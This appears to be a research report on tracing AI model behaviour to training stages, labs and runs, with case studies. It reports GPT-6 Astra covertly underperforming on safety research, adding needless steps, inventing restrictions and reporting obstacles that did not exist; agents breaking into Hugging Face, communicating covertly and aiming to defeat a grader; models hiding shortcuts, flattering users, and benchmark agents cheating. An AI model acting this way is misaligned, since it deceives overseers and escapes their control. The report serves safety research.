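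*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the quantity that the method carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning only go up to about 10³⁸, so 45% of the scores were not finite. Capping the growth fixed the overflow, but the predictions then correlated with the results of retraining at only 0.17 to 0.22, close to chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. Estimation therefore works worst for early pretraining, where retraining also takes the most compute.

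The method also needs a record of the whole training history. For a model with 1 billion parameters and the 69,369 training steps of Chang and colleagues' rerun, storing one 16-bit gradient per step would take about 139 terabytes. The full propagator matrix would have 4 × 10¹⁸ entries, so in practice an analyst has to treat each layer separately and ignore interactions between layers. The largest language model in Zhang and colleagues' timing tests had 410 million parameters, of which they trained fewer than 800,000. They describe applying their method to large models as an open question.

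### A model that nobody would have built

Even a perfect estimate of τ_S can be misleading, because a lab that didn't use stage S might not simply have skipped it. Without pretraining, the later stages would start from a model that can't form a sentence. A model that skipped only a safety stage is more plausible, but a lab that tested it would probably notice the failures and add something else.

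Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests. It would have complied with 40% if training had skipped the safety stage, and with 8% if another competent team had built an ordinary version of the stage. The stage lowered compliance by 35 percentage points, but this team's way of doing it accounts for only 3 of them. The 35-point effect is useful for deciding whether such a stage is worth having, while the team's credit should be judged by the 3-point difference.

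Replacing or reordering stages often gives a more realistic comparison. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on survey questions that divide demographic groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Every version began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on worked examples, because the later stages needed a model that could answer in the right format. Some versions then went through DPO, some through GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), and some through both, in either order.

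All the versions exaggerated whichever opinion was more common in the training data. DPO followed by GRPO exaggerated it least, while GRPO followed by DPO exaggerated it strongly. So neither method has a fixed effect that an analyst could add to the effects of other stages. Calculating the Shapley value for interacting causes like these would require results from every combination of stages, including some that can't produce a working model.

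### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Influence functions assign responsibility to individual training examples instead of stages. In the standard form, the influence of a training example z on the model's answer to a query q is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L is the model's error, ∇ its gradient at the final weights and H the Hessian over the whole training set. The score is high when learning from z moves the weights in a direction that also reduces the error on q. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is rarely true of language models. Because it uses only the final weights, it also cannot separate effects of pretraining from effects of fine-tuning, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) explains.

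Influence estimates have a mixed record on large models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters that found documents supporting the relevant fact among the 500 most influential for only 30% to 55% of queries. In a controlled test, they also trained smaller models with and without sentences that had a certain grammatical feature or stated a certain fact. The examples with high influence were relevant on average, but many lacked the feature or fact.

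Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested the method on emergent misalignment, the tendency of models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to behave badly in general. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model from Ai2, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained twelve times with different seeds. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

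The scores are clearly informative, since removing the examples that a separate classifier rated most harmful had no significant effect. But removing the worst fifth of the data left most of the misalignment in place, and a random 5% of the examples was enough to produce it. In this case it makes more sense to attribute the misalignment to the dataset as a whole than to particular examples.

The scores also depended on the model. They correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds of the same model, but between different models the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for careers and education. An outsider therefore can't calculate influence on an open model and assume that the same examples mattered in a closed one. In Lee and colleagues' pretraining runs, the rankings of individual blocks of text were not consistent even between seeds (correlations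 of at most 0.09).

Kinds of data had more consistent effects. Worked arithmetic examples had unusually strong effects, both helpful and harmful, in every run that Lee and colleagues compared. When they removed these examples from part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random.

Influence methods also disagree with one another, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A lab in dispute with a data supplier, for example, would have an obvious reason to do so.

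### Comparing saved checkpoints

A simpler approach is to test the copies of a model that its developer saved between stages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) does this with twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Ai2 used one base model to train an ordinary assistant and a version that reasons at length before it answers, each with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of final answers that a judge model rated unsafe on two sets of harmful requests.

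| Checkpoint | Assistant, SORRY-Bench | Assistant, AILuminate | Reasoning, SORRY-Bench | Reasoning, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| After SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

SFT produced most of the improvement. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both versions, and reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. But the same type of stage can have very different effects. When Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model with several objectives, the unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for following instructions to 55.7% for general tasks.

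Checkpoints taken during a stage can show when a weakness appeared. According to *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), during DPO OLMo 2 gradually became more likely to comply with harmful requests that came with distracting additions. The 32-billion-parameter version complied with 25% of these requests but almost no plain harmful requests.

The change between the checkpoints before and after a training stage is certain to equal the effect of including that stage in the full training run only when the stage comes last. Let y(A, B) be the model's behaviour after stage A and then stage B, y(A) and y(B) its behaviour after only one of them, and y(0) its behaviour after neither. Comparing checkpoints gives y(A) − y(0) as the effect of A, but the final model differs from one that skipped A by y(A, B) − y(B). These differences are equal only if B has the same effect with or without A before it.

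That condition failed in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. Comparing checkpoints would attribute all of each copy's loss of refusals to DPO, even though the 8.2-point difference between the copies was caused by the last text they saw in pretraining. The difference remained when they replaced the DPO data with human votes from Chatbot Arena.

The labels on checkpoints can mislead as well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) notes that Ai2 trained the final OLMo 3 base model partly on instruction data and reasoning traces. Some of the base model's behavior may therefore come from data usually associated with post-training.

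### What an outsider can calculate

The developer can use any of these methods if it kept the records and can pay for the computing. For everyone else, the choice of methods depends on what the developer has released.

| Method | Closed model | Open weights, private data | Fully open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without a stage | No | No | Yes, at the cost of repeating the later stages |
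| Zhang and colleagues' estimate | No | No | Only after rerunning training to record each step |
| Influence of training examples | No | Only for data the outsider adds | Yes |
| Comparing checkpoints | No | Only if the base model is also public | Yes |

Even with a fully open release, an outsider has to know exactly which weights a training stage started from. Chang and colleagues repeated Ai2's post-training of OLMo 2 1B from the weights named in its documentation. The refusal patterns of their model and Ai2's correlated at 0.811, compared with 0.933 between two of their own seeds. Ai2 had started from different weights, and anyone who missed this would have attributed the difference to the post-training recipe instead of the base model. In a second check, the correlation with Ai2's model was 0.949, compared with 0.922 between their own seeds.

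Rerunning pretraining to recover a missing record is less reliable, because reusing the seed does not reproduce the original model. The rerun would produce a record of the new model's history, and only the lab could have recorded the history of the original model.

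## What investigations of specific failures have established

Most explanations of specific failures come from the lab that trained the model, because only that lab has the training records. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, METR proposed that labs log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review those investigations in depth.

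According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, and how the models' reasoning developed. It also wants them to find out whether the models deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Its questions about the cause are whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the lab's planned remedies would address its origin.

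To investigate a failure, investigators would need enough access to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also recommends ablations, experiments that remove part of the training data to see what changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

Investigating the cause of a failure matters because the same action can have very different causes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model has bad aims. When researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations.

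### A reward that favoured goblins

The best-explained case so far is a harmless one. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's staff noticed that they were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style of conversation. In OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company reports that this style accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The ratio between the rate of mentions in Nerdy responses and the rate in all others is

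(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

This is only a correlation, though a striking one. The Nerdy personality came with a standing instruction to use language playfully, which could have produced mentions of goblins without any fault in training. People who want a nerdy assistant may also talk about fantasy games more than other users.

OpenAI next compared answers that the model had given to the same task during reinforcement learning, some of which mentioned goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers that mentioned these creatures higher. This comparison is better evidence than the traffic figures because it rules out differences between tasks. However, answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness, though in either case training reinforced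 answers that contained goblins. Swapping one word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again would settle whether the reward favoured the word itself.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a rewarded answer contains a verbal tic, the model produces the tic more often, and some of the model's answers become examples for later fine-tuning. Staff found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

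The parallel rise with and without the instruction is again a correlation, since something else in training could have increased both. The closest thing to an experiment was in mid-March 2026, when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality and mentions by GPT-5.4 fell. This shows that the personality was producing many of the mentions in everyday use, but it doesn't test the effect of the reward, because the model had already been trained.

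OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. If later models stop mentioning goblins, nobody will know how much each change contributed. Someone who looked only at GPT-5.5 would likely have blamed the people who trained it, but the evidence indicates that the habit probably began with a feature that their model didn't offer.

### One accidental change, and several deliberate ones

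Errors in training sometimes allow comparisons that no lab would set up on purpose. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reports that it accidentally penalized shortcuts in the model's written reasoning during a training run. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty therefore made the written reasoning a worse guide to what the model did.

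The penalty was accidental, so unlike in most comparisons of training practices, nobody chose it in response to how the model was already behaving. The mechanism is also plausible, since a penalty on admitting to shortcuts rewards silence about them as well as honesty. The 25-point rise is much larger than the spread of about 3 points between seeds that Lu and colleagues found for a side effect of reinforcement learning, although they studied a different behaviour in a much smaller model. The run is good evidence that the penalty had an effect, but a single run can't reliably show how large the effect would be in another.

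On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The change in behaviour was obvious, but its cause was hard to identify. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), explains that the update had combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback and memory and more recent data. OpenAI suspected in particular a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

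Restoring the earlier version was a fair test of the update as a whole, but it could not show how much each change contributed to the flattery. It compared only two of the eight possible combinations of the three changes, all of them and none of them. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they might have caused the problem. If so, testing them one at a time would have missed it. But OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release, so a single change could also have caused most of the flattery without anyone noticing.

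### Less effort on safety research

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding needless preliminary steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One researcher using Astra to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another model. OpenAI published its findings on 4 November, and the Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes them in detail in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

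To check the researchers' impression, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety description and 16% under the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. Because only the description differed, it must have caused Astra's drop, but the experiment doesn't show which part of training made Astra respond to it this way.

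OpenAI looked for an explanation in the model's written reasoning. Excluding the runs in which Astra openly refused reduced the gap from 6 points to 5. Removing runs in which Astra's reasoning stated an intention to hide that it was helping less brought the gap to 4.7 points, and removing every run with even a brief ethical doubt brought it to 0.75. This last figure may overstate how much of the underperformance the doubts caused. The safety description also made doubts more likely, so the safety tasks that remain after this filtering may be unusually innocuous. Something else that Astra learned in training could also have caused both the doubts and the reduced effort.

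A further experiment better supports the idea of excessive caution. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by 50%, which would take it from 6 points to about 9. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who thinks that Astra finds such tasks dubious but avoids refusing them outright. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. It could not rule out motives that never appear in the written reasoning, and the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform in most of the sessions that first worried its researchers.

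The search for an origin in training produced several clues:

- During reinforcement learning, the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points.
- In certain tests, one of the graders used in reinforcement learning favoured covertly reduced help over both open refusal and full completion.
- Training on one fine-tuning dataset made the model more likely to invent restrictions on its permissions and to stop work on grounds of safety. Further experiments did not show that this dataset alone could explain Astra's behaviour.
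- When OpenAI subtracted the dataset's effect on the weights from the finished model, Astra completed more of the safety tasks and the gap disappeared.

The last result seems to show what the model would have been like without the dataset. The comparison is rough because simple subtraction, unlike formal estimators of stage effects, ignores how the dataset altered later training. OpenAI did not treat the result as conclusive either.

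The clues are compatible, since Astra might have learned an excuse for stopping from the dataset, and reinforcement learning might then have rewarded it for using that excuse. To test this, OpenAI could repeat the reinforcement learning with and without the dataset, and with and without the suspect grader. Training each of the four combinations several times would show whether either cause was enough on its own, but it would be very expensive for a model of Astra's size.

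### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Of the failures investigated, the July 2026 incident has by far the longest published record, but its cause in training is the least settled. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with some of the company's usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through a shared server, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

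Two detailed reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two members of METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined what the agents did and why.

Identifying OpenAI as the lab whose agents had attacked Hugging Face took nine days and required matching the two companies' records. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a security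 alert about activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to files the agents had left behind, which included Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Both companies had also come across the same account at a third company.

Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate, and never meant to release it. But without the number of agents launched with each model, these shares do not show that the research model was more prone to attack.

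### Unsolvable tasks and earlier training

Some of the ExploitGym tasks appear to have no legitimate solution. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The same models worked on both kinds of task, so a difference between models can't explain this. Hard tasks also keep agents busy for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the exchange. Part of the effect may thus come from time spent and not from impossibility as such. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's designers that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. That exceeds OpenAI's 22%, perhaps because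 models had found unintended solutions to some of the impossible tasks.

Earlier training probably mattered too. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had rewarded several relevant habits. In one task, an agent that was meant to reproduce a program it couldn't see gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. Over one of the training runs that contributed to the model, agents probed systems outside the task more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but its more serious forms rose sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of training agents to collaborate through an official tool.

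These trends are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because models also become more capable during training, and a more capable agent finds more openings even if its inclinations stay the same. Retraining the model with the faulty tasks repaired and repeating the evaluation would test the explanation directly. OpenAI instead stopped all training of the research model and restricted access to its weights so tightly that even its own researchers could not query it when Wijk and colleagues visited. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it makes the cause harder to find.

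One sequence of events comes close to an experiment. After the shared server failed, OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it, which erased the earlier messages, and fixed the weakness they knew about. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had reached the internet and set up new ways to exchange messages. What followed the rebuild therefore cannot have required the old messages or that weakness. The cause must lie at least partly in what stayed the same, which includes the models' training, the unsolvable tasks and the agents' access to a shared server. The research model had trained while the earlier exchange existed, so it may have learned to exchange messages then and continued after the rebuild.

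### Missed warnings and other firms' weaknesses

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were doing the same, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the failure in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Checking that claim was outside the scope OpenAI set for Wijk and colleagues.

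The attack also depended on weaknesses elsewhere. The shared server ran software from JFrog that had previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face's systems had flaws too, and some of its users had left their credentials in public places. The agents used a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal as a staging post, although Modal's own platform remained secure.

Fixing any one of these might have blocked this attack, but the agents returned after the first repair, which suggests that a single fix might only have delayed them.

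Test conditions also made a large difference. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the public product's software and standing instructions. This comparison is stronger evidence than the training trends because the task stayed the same while the setting changed. It suggests that an ordinary customer would have been much less likely to see this behaviour. A lower rate is less reassuring when a lab launches tens of thousands of agents at once.

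### What OpenAI kept out of scope

OpenAI's report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face is 37 pages long and the outside investigators' report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Only OpenAI's report examines how training shaped the agents' behaviour. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, what else the agents might have been willing to do, how effective the safeguards were, or how OpenAI handled the incident. At OpenAI's request, they did cover whether the design of the test, ExploitGym, had contributed, so the investigators could examine a cause that originated with the test's designers but not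 causes that originated in OpenAI's training.

Wijk and colleagues answered much of the first group of questions in METR's proposal and almost none of the second. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. They could not run the research model, so they could not reproduce its behaviour. There was far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They found that its analysis often took the agents' point of view.

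OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. One passage they mark as redacted concerned how the research model was trained and used, which someone looking for a cause would want to know.

Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the outside report posted on the forum LessWrong, criticised its narrow scope and lack of ablations. One argued that a report cannot count as independent when the company under investigation controls redactions and future access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting decisions. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back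 and given it more data. These visits improved the account of what the agents did but did not address training.

Giving outside investigators access changed the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks online, but Wijk and colleagues found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a grader to reject answers obtained by the wrong route. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grading worked, hoping to defeat a check that OpenAI had not used. If this is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive for the attack.

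### Which explanations reach the public

Records alone rarely identified a cause in these cases. The Hugging Face investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, yet the origin of the behaviour in training remains uncertain. Two descriptions of the same code were enough to show what triggered Astra's underperformance. Investigators can use logs to decide where to look, but to establish a cause they also need a comparison in which one thing changes. For training, usually only the lab can make that comparison.

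Labs also decide what to publish, which can make causes look easier to find than they are. Suppose labs find the cause of 40 out of 100 failures, then publish half of those 40 and a tenth of the other 60. The public would see 20 failures with a known cause and 6 without, so investigations would appear to succeed 77% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

A lab can investigate a failure only after someone notices it. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery, and OpenAI's employees noticed Astra's lack of effort, which the company's monitors had mostly failed to detect. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. Even a serious failure is less likely to be found if it annoys nobody and leaves no victim.

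Four of the five cases come from OpenAI. Its models may fail in strange ways more often, or the company may investigate more and publish more of what it finds.

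## Study designs that could separate labs, teams and runs

To separate the effects of the lab, the team and the run, a researcher has to vary one while the others stay the same. Five designs can do this for different parts of the nested model.

| Design | What varies | What stays fixed | What it isolates | Main cost | Who could run it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Seed | Recipe, lab, tests | Variation between runs, and recipe differences that exceed it | GPU time | Academics for small models, labs for large ones | Carried out up to 7 billion parameters |
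| Crossed post-training | Team and base model | Task, computing budget, tests | Team, base model and how they interact | The teams' time | Anyone with open base models | Carried out with AI agents, for capability |
| Blind common testing | Lab | Tests, judges, settings | The gap between labs' models without the testers' bias | Staff and model queries | Government institutes, non-profits | Carried out in part; fuller versions proposed |
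| Generalizability study | Questions, judges, wording | The tested models | Measurement error | Model queries | Any tester | Carried out |
| Difference in differences | One lab's practice, from a known date | Tests | The effect of that practice | Little beyond testing | Outsiders | A sketch from general statistics |

### Repeating the training run

To compare two recipes, a researcher trains several models on each and compares their average failure rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs per recipe is

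n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between models made with the same recipe. In the small models that Chang and colleagues tested for jailbreaks, σ was 3.44 points. Detecting a difference of 3.5 points would therefore take 16 runs per recipe, and detecting one of 10 points would take two. The second figure assumes that the researcher already knows σ. A researcher who had to estimate it from the same four models would have only about a 37% chance of success, and would need four runs per recipe to get above 80%.

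Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten larger models, each with 7 billion parameters, for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. Each run used 256 A100 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 GPU-hours. Comparing two recipes with 16 runs each would take about 490,000 GPU-hours, or 80 days on the same 256 GPUs. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, put the rental price of the newer H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour. At that price, the comparison would cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million.

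A researcher can save some of this by post-training each base model several times. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain a model with 1 billion parameters again, but only about 32 to post-train and test one. The most efficient number of post-training runs per base model is

√[(pretraining cost / post-training cost) × (post-training variance / pretraining variance)].

With standard deviations of 2.1 points for post-training seeds and 2.7 for pretraining runs, this comes to about four. The researcher would then need 11 pretraining runs per recipe instead of 16 and use almost a quarter less computing time.

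Shortening the test saves evaluation time but can require far more training runs. When Madaan and colleagues estimated scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 100 selected questions instead of all 10,042, the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 points to 2.06. The number of runs needed grows with the square of that standard deviation, so detecting the same difference would take almost a hundred times as many.

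Recording the probability a model gives to an answer, instead of marking the answer right or wrong, may help a little. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this raised the ratio of the average score to its standard deviation from about 17 to about 26, after subtracting from the average the 25% that a model would get by guessing. Without that subtraction, the rise is much larger, from 46 to 382.

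The error bars usually reported with a test score cover only the variation from the choice of questions, so they can't replace repeated runs. On ARC-Challenge, the choice of questions contributed a standard error of about 1.4 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 0.8. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, the seeds contributed more than the questions (0.9 points against 0.5). Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that training varied about twice as much as sampling in their Greek models. They treat reruns that change only the seed as a control condition, because these show what differences appear without any other change.

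Leading labs are unlikely to repeat full training runs, because an identical second run would cost as much as the first without producing a better product. But a lab can repeat its post-training or train small replicas with the same recipe. Replicas can show whether a behaviour varies between runs and whether a difference between recipes is larger than that variation.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to large models. Madaan and colleagues found that the variation between seeds stayed roughly constant as scores rose during training, which is some reason to expect the same from longer runs. But they measured capability in models without safety training. Chang and colleagues saw no clear trend with model size. If a small replica lacks the skill to try to break out of a test environment, it also can't show how often a large model would break out.

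### Several teams, several base models

Labs normally post-train their own base models, so comparing their products can't separate the team from the base model. In a crossed design, every team post-trains every base model, and

outcome = mean + team + base model + (team × base model) + run error.

The term in brackets is the interaction, which is large when a team's methods suit some base models better than others. Here are invented failure rates for three teams:

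| | Base model 1 | Base model 2 | Base model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| Team B | 16% | 20% | 24% |
| Team C | 13% | 17% | 33% |

If team A had worked only on base model 1 and team B only on base model 2, an observer would have seen failure rates of 10% and 20% and might have credited team A with the whole gap. The full table shows that team B's failure rate is 6 percentage points higher than team A's on every base model, and that using base model 2 instead of base model 1 adds the other 4 points. Team C's failure rate is 3 points higher than team A's on the first two base models and 15 points higher on the third. Its methods may work poorly on base model 3, or it may have had an unlucky run. Distinguishing these explanations would require each team to post-train each base model at least twice.

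The base model's effect still combines the effects of the data recipe and the pretraining run. Including several base models trained on the same recipe, such as those in the DataDecide collection, would separate the two effects.

At 30 GPU-hours each, two rounds of all nine combinations would take 540 GPU-hours for models with 1 billion parameters. That is less than pretraining one of these models takes, so computing time is not the obstacle. The teams' time costs far more than the GPU time.

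Rank and colleagues avoided that cost by using AI agents as the teams. Each agent received a base model, a benchmark to improve on and ten hours on one GPU, and chose its own data and methods. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations, and the leading agents went through all of them three times. One pass cost up to about $840 in GPU time, plus from under $35 to about $910 for the agent.

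Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average score of 23.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6%. Their scores had standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.1 points between passes, respectively. By the formula for repeated runs, each agent would need about 14 passes to give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.6 points.

The software that connects an agent to its tools made a large difference for some agents and none for others. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% with OpenAI's own software but 7.7% with the open-source alternative OpenCode, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% with either. The OpenCode figures come from single passes, but a 12-point drop is large compared with the usual variation. "Team" in such a study therefore means the agent together with its tools. One way to separate the two is to keep the agent's underlying model fixed. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which used the same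 28 combinations, did this by using GLM-5.2 throughout its comparison of several ways of organising an agent's work.

Some agents cheated in a way that defeats a crossed design. They downloaded a finished model and submitted it instead of training the base model they were given, which would have credited them with the work of the developer's team. Rank and colleagues used a judge model to look for cheating and gave offenders the base model's score. Comparing the submitted weights with those of the assigned base model would be a more direct check.

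All seven benchmarks measured capability. Researchers could use the same grid to study side effects on safety by running refusal tests on the submitted models. Human teams could replace the agents, either in a competition or in a design modeled on "many-analyst" studies, where independent research teams answer one question from the same data.

Chang and colleagues in effect ran a small crossed study of safety when they swapped the safety data in their post-training. They used two datasets in place of teams and trained the same three base models on each. The pretraining run's effect on which jailbreaks worked hardly depended on the safety data. Sharing a run raised the correlation between two models by 0.175 with the first dataset and 0.178 with the second.

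### The same tests for every lab

In a fair comparison of labs, one tester would run the same tests, with the same judges and settings, on every lab's models without knowing which lab made each model. This would keep the tester's bias out of the measured gap between labs, but the gap would still combine the effects of lab, recipe and run.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a partial version of such a study, in which each used its internal safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) published its own results the same day. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other. Neither aimed for an exact comparison, and both listed differences they could not control.

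Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts, almost certainly because the software presented tools in an unfamiliar way. The software also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have particularly disadvantaged o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic had to modify its blackmail scenarios for two of OpenAI's models, so those results weren't comparable with the rest. It ran the main automated audit on the Claude models with their extended reasoning turned off.

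The choice of prompts also favoured Claude in one of OpenAI's tests. People had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them on Claude. Prompts chosen this way expose the weaknesses of the original targets and may miss those of other models. Claude did well on this test, as OpenAI had expected.

The graders also complicated the comparison. A Claude model scored Anthropic's tests, usually with no information about which model it was scoring, though a few models gave their names in their answers. In a jailbreak test, OpenAI's automatic grader made mistakes on every model, but more on Claude. After reading many of the errors, OpenAI concluded that they explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models.

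Even with perfect controls, the comparison would still have been limited to two labs and six models. Bowman and colleagues found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models on most tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse much more readily. Which lab looked safer therefore depended on which OpenAI model was compared.

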